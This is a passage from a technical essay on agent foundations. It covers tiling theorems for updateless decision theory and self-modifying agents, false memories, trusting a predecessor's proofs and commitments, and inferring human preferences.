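A policy-point is one observation paired with one response, and a policy is a set of policy-points. Each self-modifying action $a_m$ has a list of policy-points that it forces and a harmless imitation $\hat a_m$, such as the robot pretending to use the soldering iron. We eliminate $a_m$ from a policy by replacing it with its imitation and writing the forced policy-points into the policy. Repeating this until no self-modifying actions remain gives the effective policy, $\mathrm{eff}(\pi)$.

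| Observation | Original policy | Effective policy |
|---|---|---|
| Monday evening, bench clear | Solder in the rule "test Tuesday's board first" | Pretend to solder |
| Tuesday morning, faulty board | Replace chip A at once | Test the board first |

Under either policy, the robot appears to solder on Monday and tests the board on Tuesday. The original policy's entry for Tuesday has no effect, because the robot has overwritten it by then.

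Modification here is simpler than it would be for a real robot. Every modification succeeds. The list of forced policy-points is fixed in advance, which rules out a change such as "do the opposite of whatever my policy now says". A series of modifications also can't keep undoing itself forever, because such a policy would have no effective version.

### Updateless decision theory

The theorems concern agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009 in response to Yudkowsky's early writing on a related theory. UDT chooses the response the agent would have wanted to commit to before making its observation. One would therefore expect a UDT agent not to need commitments, and self-modification is often a way of making one.

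Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging shows how this differs from the usual theories. Omega, who can predict the agent perfectly, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for \$10. If it lands tails, Omega predicts whether the agent would have paid after heads, and gives it \$100 if so and nothing otherwise. The agent knows all this.

Now suppose the coin has landed heads. Causal decision theory judges an action by its effects, and paying has the single effect of losing \$10. Evidential decision theory also refuses, because the agent already knows that the coin landed heads, so paying is no longer good news about anything. UDT evaluates paying from before the flip. An agent that pays can then expect

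$$\tfrac12\cdot(-10)+\tfrac12\cdot100=45$$

dollars, while an agent that refuses can expect nothing, so UDT pays.

If an agent that follows causal or evidential decision theory does this calculation before the coin lands, it will want to change itself into an agent that pays, since the change is worth \$45. These theories therefore don't tile in this case. A UDT agent has no reason to change itself, since it would pay anyway. Whether a successor that has seen the coin land heads should still pay, knowing it will lose money, is a separate question.

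UDT 1.0, Dai's first version, chooses one policy-point at a time:

$$\pi^*(o)=\arg\max_{a}\;\mathbb E_p\bigl(u\mid\pi^*(o)=a\bigr)$$

Here $p$ is the agent's prior, which it doesn't update on the observation $o$. The symbol $\pi^*$ is the agent's own name for its policy, so the condition $\pi^*(o)=a$ means "I respond to $o$ with $a$". The agent can use this name without knowing which actions the policy specifies.

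Dai noticed that this version can fail to coordinate with itself. Someone offers the agent a red button and a green one. After it chooses, they erase its memory of the choice, tell it this is the second round, and let it choose again. It gets \$10 if it presses green both times, \$5 if it presses red both times, and nothing if the choices differ.

Suppose the agent assigns probability $q$ to its other instance pressing red and doesn't treat its own choice as evidence about the other. Green is then worth $10(1-q)$ and red is worth $5q$, so the agent presses green only if $q<\tfrac23$. With $q=0.8$, green is worth \$2 and red \$4. Both instances press red and get \$5, and neither could do better by changing only its own choice. The announcement of the second round makes the observations different. If the two rounds looked identical, a single policy-point would cover both, and the agent would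 press green.

Dai's remedy, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb E_p\bigl(u\mid\pi^*=\pi\bigr)$$

It compares the four ways of pressing the two buttons, which are worth \$10, \$5, \$0 and \$0, and picks green twice.

### A theorem for each version

A tiling theorem needs some assumption that the environment is fair, because an environment could otherwise simply punish agents that leave themselves unmodified. An environment may punish an agent for walking east, since the agent can walk in another direction. It would be unfair to punish it for being written in C++ instead of Python. Demski and colleagues express this as Policy Fairness, which requires that policies with the same effective behaviour have the same value:

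$$\mathrm{eff}(\pi_1)=\mathrm{eff}(\pi_2)\;\Longrightarrow\;\mathbb E_p(u\mid\pi^*=\pi_1)=\mathbb E_p(u\mid\pi^*=\pi_2)$$

Under this assumption, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. For any such policy $\pi_m$, the effective policy $\mathrm{eff}(\pi_m)$ contains no self-modification, so it is its own effective policy. The two policies therefore have the same effective behaviour, and by Policy Fairness they have the same value. The agent may still modify itself when policies tie. This is less worrying than the indifference of Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent, because this agent values a modification by the behaviour it leads to.

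We can't learn much about trust from the theorem, because a single calculation fixes every response, so the agent never makes one decision that relies on trusting another. A real agent also can't work this way. With 100 possible observations and two responses to each, it would have to compare $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, policies before doing anything, so a capable agent has to do some of its thinking when a situation arises.

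UDT 1.0 does this, but it needs a second assumption, because an agent stuck on the red buttons would gain by changing itself into a UDT 1.1 agent. Let $\bar\pi$ be the list of responses the agent will actually give. Policy Coordination requires, for every policy $\pi$ and every observation $o$, that

$$\mathbb E_p(u\mid\pi^*=\pi)\ge\mathbb E_p(u\mid\pi^*=\bar\pi)\;\Longrightarrow\;\mathbb E_p\bigl(u\mid\pi^*(o)=\pi(o)\bigr)\ge\mathbb E_p\bigl(u\mid\pi^*(o)=\bar\pi(o)\bigr)$$

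If a policy is at least as good as the agent's own overall, each of its responses must look at least as good. The agent with $q=0.8$ violates this condition because pressing green twice is worth more than pressing red twice, but green looks worse at each button.

Under both assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it did, and took such an action $a_m$ after some observation. Policy Fairness implies that the effective version of its policy is exactly as good as the policy itself. Policy Coordination then implies that the effective policy's response to that observation looks at least as good as $a_m$. But that response isn't a self-modification, so the agent didn't strictly prefer $a_m$.

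Demski and colleagues aren't satisfied with this proof either. It assumes almost directly that the agent considers its own decisions good, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". The agent doesn't reason about how it makes decisions, so the theorem can't explain why it should trust its decisions.

### Trusting a decision without knowing it

Their third theorem does involve such reasoning. An agent facing observation $o$ could take a self-modifying action $a_m$ that forces it to respond to a different observation $\bar o$ with $\bar a$. For example, on Monday the repair robot could solder in the rule "if Tuesday's board is faulty, replace chip A" instead of leaving Tuesday's choice open.

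The proof uses two descriptions of a response to $\bar o$. Let $D$ be whatever UDT 1.0 selects there:

$$D=\arg\max_{a'}\;\mathbb E_p\bigl(u\mid\pi^*(\bar o)=a'\bigr)$$

Let $J$ be the response to $\bar o$ that belongs to the best pair of responses to the two observations, when the response to $o$ isn't a self-modification:

$$J=\arg\max_{a'}\;\max_{a}\;\mathbb E_p\bigl(u\mid\pi^*(o)=a\,\wedge\,\pi^*(\bar o)=a'\bigr)$$

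The agent can reason about $D$ and $J$ without having worked out which responses they are. In the following assumptions, $a$ again ranges over actions that are not self-modifications.

- **Limited Self-Modification.** Each self-modifying action changes exactly one policy-point, which isn't its own, and can't force further self-modification.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** Forcing a response is worth the same as merely pretending to, given that the agent would respond that way anyway: $\mathbb E_p(u\mid\pi^*(o)=a_m)=\mathbb E_p(u\mid\pi^*(o)=\hat a_m\wedge\pi^*(\bar o)=\bar a)$.
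- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** The agent expects at least as much from "the best response, whatever it is" as from any particular pair of responses: $\max_a\mathbb E_p(u\mid\pi^*(o)=a\wedge\pi^*(\bar o)=J)\ge\max_{a,a'}\mathbb E_p(u\mid\pi^*(o)=a\wedge\pi^*(\bar o)=a')$.
- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that the response it would choose at $\bar o$ is also the one that belongs to the best pair: $p(D=J)=1$.
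- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0: $p(\pi^*(\bar o)=D)=1$.

Each line of the proof uses one of these assumptions, except the second, which follows because the best pair is at least as good as the pair in the first:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb E_p(u\mid\pi^*(o)=a_m)&=\mathbb E_p\bigl(u\mid\pi^*(o)=\hat a_m\wedge\pi^*(\bar o)=\bar a\bigr)\\
&\le\max_{a,a'}\mathbb E_p\bigl(u\mid\pi^*(o)=a\wedge\pi^*(\bar o)=a'\bigr)\\
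&\le\max_a\mathbb E_p\bigl(u\mid\pi^*(o)=a\wedge\pi^*(\bar o)=J\bigr)\\
&=\max_a\mathbb E_p\bigl(u\mid\pi^*(o)=a\wedge\pi^*(\bar o)=D\bigr)\\
&=\max_a\mathbb E_p\bigl(u\mid\pi^*(o)=a\bigr)
\end{aligned}$$

The last line omits the condition about $D$ because the agent is already certain of it. Some ordinary action is therefore at least as good as $a_m$. The robot leaves Tuesday's choice open because it knows how it will make that choice, even if it doesn't know what it will choose.

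This result respects the Vingean principle, at least formally, but Faith in Joint Argmax is a strong assumption. Suppose the robot values "on Tuesday, replace chip A" at 0.7 but "on Tuesday, do whatever my calculation recommends" at only 0.6, because it suspects a bug in the calculation. It has a good reason to solder in the rule. The assumption rules out all such doubts. The agent may not know which response it will choose, but it must never underestimate how good that response will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle.

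Action Coordination improves on an earlier version of the proof, which assumed that learning one response never changes which other response is best. That assumption excludes even a robot that orders a part on Monday and fits it on Tuesday. Action Coordination allows such dependence, as long as the choice the agent would make at $\bar o$ also belongs to the best pair. It still excludes the agent that expects its other instance to press red.

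Limited Self-Modification excludes the most important case for this theory. A new controller changes the robot's response to almost everything, so the theorem doesn't apply to the robot's choice between controllers. Demski and colleagues expect a considerably weaker restriction to be enough, but think some restriction will remain necessary for agents that learn. An agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change is, because some of the consequences are always still to come.

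### When the environment isn't fair

Counterfactual mugging is fair in this sense, because Omega responds only to what the agent would do. Soares's Precommitment game is not fair, because Omega reads Rob's code, so neither these theorems nor the one about realistic agents applies to it. Real agents may well face unfair environments like this if others can inspect their code and insist on a design they understand.

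Fine-Grained Fairness can fail even if nobody reads any code, because a UDT agent treats its choices as evidence. Suppose the repair robot will get a new controller next week. Nine other robots have the same present controller and will also get new ones, and one more robot already has the new type. Robots with the same controller make the same decisions. Each robot could give away its spare parts, which lowers its own utility by 1 and raises every other robot's by 0.3.

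If the robot solders in a rule today that it will give its parts away next week, that is evidence that the nine will do the same, so the rule is worth $9\cdot0.3-1=1.7$. But suppose the decision next week is evidence only about the tenth robot, perhaps because the nine will get their new controllers much later. Giving the parts away is then worth $0.3-1=-0.7$, so the successor would refuse. The robot values the same action more when a rule forces it than when the successor freely chooses it, so by its own standards it has a reason to bind its successor.

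One could defend the assumption as a sanity check, since a decision theory that failed to tile even in a fair environment would be seriously flawed. That seems reasonable for a first theorem, but anyone applying the result to a real system has to show that outcomes in its environment depend only on the system's decisions and not on how it reaches them.

### Agents that are not logically omniscient

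If the agent in these theorems were logically omniscient and knew its own program, it would know every response it will give. Any other response would have probability zero, so the expected utility conditional on that response would be undefined. The third theorem is therefore informative only for an agent that hasn't finished its calculations.

Such an agent also has to reason about its own expectations, since $D$ and $J$ are defined by expectations and appear inside another one. The reflection principle of Christiano and his co-authors might make this consistent, but not in a feasibly computable way. Logical inductors handle some self-reference well, but Demski and colleagues find that the inductors don't support a suitable version of UDT. Demski and Martín Soto worked on extra conditions in 2023, but the version of UDT they obtained wasn't very good and didn't lead to a tiling theorem.

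One difficulty with UDT is that a logical inductor's early beliefs, which serve as the prior, can be almost anything because the inductor has done little computation. An agent using UDT does what those early beliefs would have committed it to, so it follows the opinions it had when it knew least. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* describes a trade-off between letting a later action depend on new information and not doing so, and a nearly arbitrary prior isn't a good basis for making that trade-off.

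A variant of counterfactual mugging suggests how the agent ought to behave. Omega now uses a biased coin, with every bias equally likely beforehand, and shows the agent some practice flips before the one that counts. Suppose that, after tails, Omega asks whether the agent would have paid *given the practice flips it saw*. If $h$ is the probability of heads after those flips, paying is worthwhile when

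$$100(1-h)>10h$$

which means $h<\tfrac{10}{11}$. Nine heads in nine practice flips give $h=\tfrac{10}{11}$ exactly, and ten in ten give $\tfrac{11}{12}$, so the agent refuses after the tenth.

Suppose instead that Omega pays out with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying across all the practice flips it might have seen. The agent should pay even after ten heads, because its willingness to pay in that case raises its chance of getting the \$100 in every other case. UDT 1.1 gives the right answer in both versions, since it takes the practice flips into account only when Omega does.

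Demski and colleagues would like an agent's own thinking to work in the same way. They divide the expected utility of a choice $\phi$ among the possible observations:

$$\mathbb E_p(u\mid\phi)=\sum_{o}p(o\mid\phi)\,\mathbb E_p(u\mid\phi,o)$$

If $\phi$ changes only the value of the branch the agent is in, and not the probability of any branch, then UDT chooses as an ordinary agent would after learning $o$. An early prior would then do less harm, because the agent would use what it later worked out unless it had a specific reason not to.

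However, it isn't clear what counts as an observation when the agent learns something by thinking. They propose treating the agent's entire state of belief as the observation. But a logical inductor gives probabilities to only finitely many sentences at any time, and a sentence listing all those probabilities is too long to be one of those sentences. Sam Eisenstat's unpublished Bayesian Logical Induction adds rules for such long sentences, so that each change of belief becomes an ordinary update on the new list of probabilities. However, the rules allow an agent to be certain that tomorrow's list will be the same as today's, in which case any change would be an event it had given probability zero. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few more conditions would let them adapt UDT 1.0 to agents of this kind, and they call the theorem they hope for "still woefully unrealistic".

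Demski has continued to work on the coordination assumptions. In notes on communication and trust, abramdemski (2025) recounts that Garrabrant suggested letting instances of UDT communicate after hearing him speak at a conference on agent foundations. This might help in the button case. If the first instance could leave a note that it had pressed green, and expected the second to believe it, the second would no longer have a reason to press red. Demski's first informal proof sketch was wrong, and he discarded several formal drafts and started over.

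## Whether a successor can rely on its predecessor

A note saying "I pressed green" helps the second instance only if that instance has reason to believe it. A successor likewise needs reason to trust everything else it inherits, because its memories may be false, its predecessor's conclusions may be wrong, and its commitments may come from an agent that knew much less than it does.

### Memories that the environment can change

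AIXI can't represent the possibility that its memories are false, because its formula takes the history so far as given and uses it to reweight hypotheses about the environment. Suppose the repair robot runs an approximation of AIXI, and a visitor edits its log so that board 12, which passed a test, appears to have failed. The robot then rejects every deterministic hypothesis in which the board passed, including the true one. Its hypotheses are about which percepts follow which actions, and it treats the log as the list of percepts it received, so no hypothesis can represent an error in the log. It can still represent errors in a notebook on the bench, because the notebook is part of the environment.

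Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, moved the agent's memory into the environment but left its code outside. After each action, the environment writes the agent's entire next memory:

$$m_{t+1}=o_t$$

Here $o_t$ is a complete history of actions and observations, supplied by the environment, and it can be false. Memories are true if the memory at step $t$ contains exactly $t-1$ exchanges and each memory extends the previous one without changing it. Otherwise they are counterfeit. The agents in the first set of results don't consider that their memories might be counterfeit, and they act on whatever they remember.

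An agent with unlimited computing power and a deterministic policy can prove that some memories are counterfeit. It can work out what it would have done at each point in the recorded history and compare this with the recorded actions. Suppose the log records that the robot replaced chip A after a test pointed to chip B. If the robot's policy never does this, the log is false. The same check can reveal a false observation, but only if the robot would have responded to it with a different action from the one recorded.

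A false history can also pass the check. Orseau and Ring prove this with an environment that lets the agent act for $N$ steps, deletes the second half of them from its memory, changes the last remaining observation and starts again. The agent has no recorded reaction to the changed observation, so all its recorded actions still match its policy. With $N=10$, the agent remembers only 500 steps after 1,000, and the environment has tampered with its memory 100 times. The environment can also test how the agent reacts to different observations by showing it one, recording the reaction, restoring its earlier memory and showing it another.

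A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps. For agents that have one, Orseau and Ring give arguments instead of full proofs, and the result depends on the agent's goal. An agent that maximises reward, such as AIXI, stops exploring in some environments, and a program can then predict its actions. The environment can use these predictions to construct a second past of the right length, with the actions the agent would have taken, and switch between the two pasts at every step. The same method can fool an agent that tries only to predict its observations.

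An agent that seeks knowledge seems harder to fool. Orseau and Ring argue that an environment can deceive it only finitely many times, because forging a consistent history would require predicting the agent's actions. If those actions were predictable, some false hypothesis could differ from the truth only in what happens after an action the agent never takes. The agent would never find the difference, which contradicts an earlier result about how such agents learn. Orseau and Ring admit a gap in the argument, since a forger might not need to predict the agent if it could mechanically rewrite the true history into another consistent one. Encrypting the records doesn't solve the problem in general, because it works at best in environments that let the agent write to its own memory.

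The consistency check works because the agent is deterministic, but determinism can also be a weakness. Orseau and Ring describe an environment that keeps resetting the agent's memory to the same state. Suppose there are two buttons, and the agent gets a reward only for pressing a different button from the one it pressed at the second step. A deterministic agent always acts the same way given the same memory, so it never gets a reward. An agent that flips a coin gets one about half the time. But a random agent can't easily check its history, because it might have taken almost any recorded action. Orseau and Ring leave this problem open.

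They also leave open what happens if the environment can change the agent's code, since a different program might then have chosen the earlier actions. Every successor with new code has this problem. The repair robot's new controller inherits a log of what the old controller did, so it learns nothing by comparing the log with its own policy. To check the log, it would need a copy of the old program and enough computing power to run it. A more capable successor may well have the computing power, but the copy is another inherited record that someone could have changed.

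An agent that knows its memory may be false doesn't even know how many steps it has lived through. To decide what kind of environment it is in, it needs the probability of finding itself with memory $m$. Orseau and Ring propose adding up all the ways this could happen:

$$\rho^*(m)=\sum_{q}\sum_{t}\;\sum_{a_{1:t}\,:\,q(a_{1:t})_t=m}w_q\,\frac{\gamma_t}{\Gamma\,|A|^t}$$

Here $w_q$ is the prior weight of environment $q$, and $|A|$ is the number of possible actions. The discount $\gamma_t$ gives later steps less weight, and $\Gamma$ is the sum of all the discounts. The formula avoids a regress by treating every sequence of $t$ actions as equally likely. Otherwise, to know its earlier actions, the agent would have to know what it remembered when it took them, which is part of what it is trying to find out.

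Under this formula, an accurate record can get a lower probability than a fabricated one. Suppose the memory is a patternless list of 20 presses of two buttons. An environment that accurately records the agent's presses produces this list with probability $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. An environment that always displays this list, whatever the agent does, takes about 20 bits to describe, so its weight is also about $2^{-20}$. But the recording environment displays the list only at step 20, while the other displays it at every step. With $\gamma_t=0.9^t$, the recording environment is therefore about 80 times less likely, ignoring the fixed number of bits needed to describe each environment. A slower discount spreads the weight over more steps and raises this ratio, to about 120 for $\gamma_t=0.99^t$. Orseau and Ring suspect that there may be no perfect way to assign these probabilities.

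The model is extreme because the environment can rewrite all of the agent's evidence. A real successor can compare the log with the boards on the shelf, so a forger would have to change both to deceive it.

### A note that reports a proof

A conclusion can be easier to check than a memory, because the successor can sometimes derive it again. But an agent that acts only on proofs often has to repeat the derivation, even when it knows that its predecessor reasoned correctly. This is the naturalistic trust paradox, which Weaver adapted in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper on tiling agents.

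In the paradox, a machine $M$ is allowed to take a certain action once it has verified a sentence $A_0$. It builds an assistant that reasons in the same formal system $S$ and reports when it has proved $A_0$. When the report arrives, $M$ learns that $A_0$ is provable in $S$, but because of Löb's theorem it can't infer that $A_0$ is true. $M$ must therefore check every line of the proof itself, although it already knows the proof is valid.

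The repair robot's new controller is in the same position if it finds a note from the old one that reads "I proved in $T$ that board 17 works". The problem also arises when an agent relies on its own work. In Weaver's second case, called reflective trust, $M$ has a short proof that a proof of $A_0$ exists, and even a program that would write it out, but the full proof is astronomically long. $M$ can't act on this result, even though $M$ proved it itself.

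Weaver points out that a simple change to $M$'s permissions solves both cases. Whenever $M$ may act on a sentence $A$, it may also act on "$A$ is provable in $S$". This is safe if $S$ is sound, because if $S$ proves that $A$ is provable, then $A$ is provable and therefore true. The change also avoids the circular standard that made the robot release every board, since each new permission depends on one that $M$ already has. Weaver developed his logic of assertibility for harder cases this change doesn't cover.

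The change removes the logical obstacle, but the successor still has to decide whether checking is worth the time. Suppose the old controller spent a week finding a million-line proof. If the note gives only the result, a successor of the same speed needs another week to find the proof again. If the proof is attached, checking it might take a second. Accepting the note without checking takes no time, but someone may have forged it, or the old controller may have had a bug.

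A robot that maximises expected utility can weigh these options. Suppose, as before, that releasing a faulty board loses as much utility as repairing 100 boards gains, and let $p$ be the probability that the note is wrong. If deriving the result again takes as long as repairing two boards, the robot should accept the note when $100p<2$, or $p$ is below 2%. If checking an attached proof takes only a hundredth of the time needed to repair a board, the robot should skip the check only when $p$ is below 0.01%. A predecessor should therefore leave its proofs as well as its results, so that its work remains useful.

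A stored proof is also harder to corrupt than a stored memory, because checking the proof catches any change that makes a step invalid. But the proof that a board works starts from the board's test readings. If someone has altered the readings in the log, the robot can check a valid proof and still release a faulty board.

Sometimes a successor can't confirm a correct conclusion. In the finite chain of weaker theories, each robot could approve the next because its own theory was stronger. The third robot could use the theorem about the hydra to prove that a repair method always finishes. The fourth robot, which uses only Peano arithmetic, couldn't verify this proof because it relies on an axiom the robot doesn't accept. It couldn't prove the third robot's theory sound either. Using weaker theories down the chain therefore lets predecessors trust their successors but makes it harder for successors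 to use their predecessors' results.

Even so, Weaver considers it easier to accept a report than to delegate. A machine that accepts a report has to approve one judgement about one action, whereas a predecessor that delegates has to vouch for every judgement its successor might make. The robot's new controller needs only permission to release board 17 when it knows $\Box W(17)$, but the old controller needed a general proof covering every board before handing over. A designer can grant the permission without changing what the robot can prove, but can't supply the general proof that way. The successor also has a finite number of notes and can deal with each one when it needs it, while the predecessor would have to vouch for notes that haven't been written yet.

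### Commitments from a predecessor that knew less

Even a successor with accurate memories and valid proofs may have a reason to ignore its predecessor's commitments. In counterfactual mugging, a successor that has seen the coin land heads knows that paying will lose it \$10 and gain it nothing. Under UDT, it should still pay, because the policy of paying had an expected value of \$45 before the flip.

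The policy earns this money only if successors follow it, so a predecessor whose successors recalculate everything can't expect the \$45.

In a comment under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky describes learning as reacting to new information in the way one's past self would have wanted. On this view, an updateless successor doesn't have to ignore what it has learned. It can learn anything it likes, because new information doesn't set it against its past self.

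Consistency alone doesn't require the successor to pay. Another commenter mentions sophisticated choice, a standard theory in philosophy in which an agent plans around what it predicts it will later do. Such an agent knows it will refuse Omega, so it never plans to pay and never breaks a plan. But it would still turn itself into an agent that pays if it had the chance before the flip, as someone pointed out in reply. The argument for keeping the commitment therefore has to rest on what the commitment earns.

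The predecessor calculates those earnings with its own prior, which may be a poor guide. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* begins with a version in which Omega returns every week and asks for \$100, always because of the same coin flip. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid \$10,000 for every week in which the agent would have given up the \$100. From before the flip, a week of paying is worth

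$$\tfrac12\cdot10{,}000-\tfrac12\cdot100=4{,}950$$

dollars, so UDT pays for ever. After 100 weeks, the agent has given up \$10,000 for the sake of a world that it has known from the start isn't real. Omega could also use a digit of a mathematical constant instead of a coin. The successor would then be paying for a possibility that existed only because its predecessor hadn't done the calculation.

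Keeping a commitment can be expensive in these cases, but the prior correctly gives the coin even odds. In the essay's other example, Lizard World, the prior is badly wrong. Suppose the predecessor thought it equally likely that it would end up on Earth or in a world of lizards who reward agents for not being updateless. If paying Omega is worth \$45 on Earth, and the lizards give \$60 to agents whose policy is to refuse, then refusing is worth $\tfrac12\cdot60=30$ dollars in expectation and paying only $\tfrac12\cdot45=22.5$. The successor therefore refuses on Earth, however much evidence it has that it will never meet a lizard. An agent needs a broad prior to learn, but a broad prior will contain many strange worlds like this one.

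In the essay, an imaginary defender of UDT argues that an agent has no choice but to trust its prior, because the prior is its most accurate description of reality. The author answers that an agent can consistently expect other beliefs, most obviously its own later ones, to be more accurate if it doesn't yet know them in detail. Suppose designers want an AI system to use the human prior, but have only narrowed it down to two candidates. If the system could find out which one is right, they would hardly want it to keep acting as if both were equally likely. The defender agrees that in this case the system should learn.

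The defender also argues that any agent that gives up updatelessness will have a reason to modify itself back. The author replies that UDT has no known tiling theorem, so nobody knows whether UDT itself would avoid self-modification. Demski and colleagues have since sketched several such theorems, but these use the agent's prior to evaluate every option, so they can't show that a successor with better information should defer to it.

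Even a predecessor with a good prior may not be able to find the best policy. MIRI points out that the smaller, earlier self has to search through all the possible policies. With 10 possible observations and 4 actions, there are $10\cdot4=40$ observation-action pairs but $4^{10}=1{,}048{,}576$ policies. An eleventh observation adds only 4 pairs but quadruples the number of policies. A successor that has already made its observation only has to compare 4 actions.

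The predecessor could commit to a program instead of a complete table of responses. A short program can cover any number of observations, but if the predecessor can't predict what the program will do, it again has to rely on trust.

### Keeping only some commitments

In several proposals, the successor only partly keeps its predecessor's commitments. One of them, Eventual Learning, makes commitments expire. The agent follows UDT, but at step $t$ it uses as its prior the beliefs it had at an earlier step $f(t)$. Since $f$ grows without limit, the prior slowly comes to include everything the agent learns.

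Suppose $f(t)=t/2$ and the agent sees the result of a coin flip at step 50. It keeps paying Omega until step 100, when its delayed prior includes the result, and then stops. If Omega comes at step 200 with a new coin, the agent pays, because its prior dates from step 100. It therefore keeps the benefits of updatelessness in recent cases without having to pay forever in an old one. But at the start, the agent can foresee that it will stop paying, and would prefer to prevent this. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* uses Eventual Learning mainly to show how UDT can fail to learn, and doesn't endorse it as a rule of rationality.

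The essay also suggests letting the possible worlds bargain. Suppose the agent has \$500 and Omega will visit five times about the same coin flip, with the weekly stakes unchanged. The agent then maximises the product of its money in the two worlds instead of the average.

| Times the agent pays | Money if the coin favours it | Money if it has to pay | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 250,000 |
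| 1 | 10,500 | 400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | 20,500 | 300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | 30,500 | 200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | 40,500 | 100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | 50,500 | 0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops. This seems closer to how a person might behave, but the essay says the idea isn't worked out. In particular, the agent gains nothing from the bargain in the world where it has to pay, so it isn't clear why it would agree there.

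In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, an early stage of a logical inductor chooses the policy for a later stage. Because the early stage knows so little, it can believe in useful correlations that a better-informed stage might no longer see. However, it chooses among programs blindly, and according to the post, policies with a structure that makes them easier to understand would be preferable.

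A commenter under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* would let agents update on the results of their own calculations, but not on observations. The successor would keep its promise about the coin but drop the one about the mathematical constant. Thinking clearly would then never put an agent at a disadvantage by its own standards. The post's author replies that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of information. He also worries that other agents may not follow the same rule and may exploit those that do.

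In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin distinguish learning a fact from thinking of a new possibility. Their example is a version of Chicken, in which two players drive towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. Alice plays against a predictor who foresees her policy and moves first. She gets −10 if they crash. If she will keep going whatever happens, an ordinary predictor swerves and she gets 0. If she will swerve when the predictor keeps going, it keeps going and she gets −1. Alice therefore commits to keep going.

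Then the predictor keeps going, and Alice realizes for the first time that some predictors are crazy and never swerve. If the probability of a crazy predictor is $c$, her policy of keeping going is worth $-10c$, while swerving is worth −1, so she should swerve if $c$ is above 0.1. An open-minded Alice asks what value she should have given $c$ at the start, had she thought of crazy predictors. If the answer is 0.05, she keeps her commitment, even though the predictor in front of her is probably crazy. If it is 0.2, she drops the commitment, because her earlier self made it without considering something important.

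An ordinary predictor can take advantage of this. If it foresees that Alice will settle on 0.2, it can keep going just to make her think of crazy predictors. She then swerves and gets −1, whereas a stubborn Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that would have been best from the start according to its revised prior. They would rather let Alice be exploited sometimes than have her keep a commitment that she now thinks she should never have made.

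## Passing on a goal the predecessor cannot state

Alice could reconsider her commitment because she knew exactly how bad a crash would be for her. The theorems about self-modification and trust likewise assume that someone has already written down the goal. Humans who build an AI system usually can't do this, so the system has to work out what they want.

Demski and Garrabrant describe a variant of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a machine tries to help a human while finding out what the human wants. In their variant, an adult takes the machine's place and a toddler the human's. The toddler throws a biscuit on the floor and then cries for it, so her preferences seem inconsistent. She wants to stay up until the sun has finished its bath in the sea, but her picture of the world is wrong and this will never happen. She refuses to go to bed, but if the adult asks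 whether she wants the red or the blue pyjamas for bed, she says blue. The adult can help her only by being more capable than she is, but that also means she can't supervise the adult very well.

### Separating preferences from errors

One could try to infer the toddler's preferences from what she does. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function $R$, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows this policy completely, so it can predict everything the person will do and has nothing more to learn by watching.

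Every reward function is still possible. Whatever $R$ is, there is a planner that ignores $R$ and always returns $\pi$. Suppose the toddler always takes a biscuit when she could have had an apple. Each of these explanations fits perfectly:

| Value of biscuit | Value of apple | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | Takes the better option |
| −1 | 1 | Takes the worse option |
| 0 | 0 | Takes the biscuit whatever it is worth |

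If the adult gives her biscuits and the second explanation is true, she gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. Tossing a coin each time gives her 0 on average, so she loses 1 under either of the first two explanations, and no other rule has a smaller worst-case loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and others, which implies that for any policy the helper follows, the loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function.

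One might hope to rule out the strange explanations because they are more complicated. But for any planner $p$, we can define an opposite planner by $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$, and then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

A person who wants the opposite of what we think, and who always plans for the opposite of what they want, behaves exactly as they would if we were right about them. Describing this person takes only two more minus signs, so we can't use a preference for short descriptions to tell a goal from its negation. We also can't use it to rule out the planner that ignores its reward function, because that explanation is hardly longer than a description of the policy. No explanation can be much shorter than a description of the policy, since applying an explanation's planner to its reward function produces the policy.

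These results assume a programming language that can briefly express simple operations such as negation. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any sensible explanation of human behaviour is considerably more complex than the strange ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann can't prove the conjecture, partly because nobody has a formal definition of "sensible". But the result about negation doesn't depend on it, and is enough to show that simplicity doesn't identify the goal.

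Adults still judge what a toddler wants, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour alone, such as that a crying child probably hasn't got what she wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and think that a few of them, with plenty of data, might be enough to infer the rest. A successor that could read its predecessor's program would have evidence beyond behaviour, but it would still need an assumption about which parts of the program are goals and which are faults.

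A person may also have no single reward function. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that an organism's values come from many mechanisms that evolved at different times and respond to different contexts, and that no utility function can combine them. If this is right, a helper that needs a utility function has to construct one, including rules for conflicts the person never settled.

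### A goal that refers to a mistaken model

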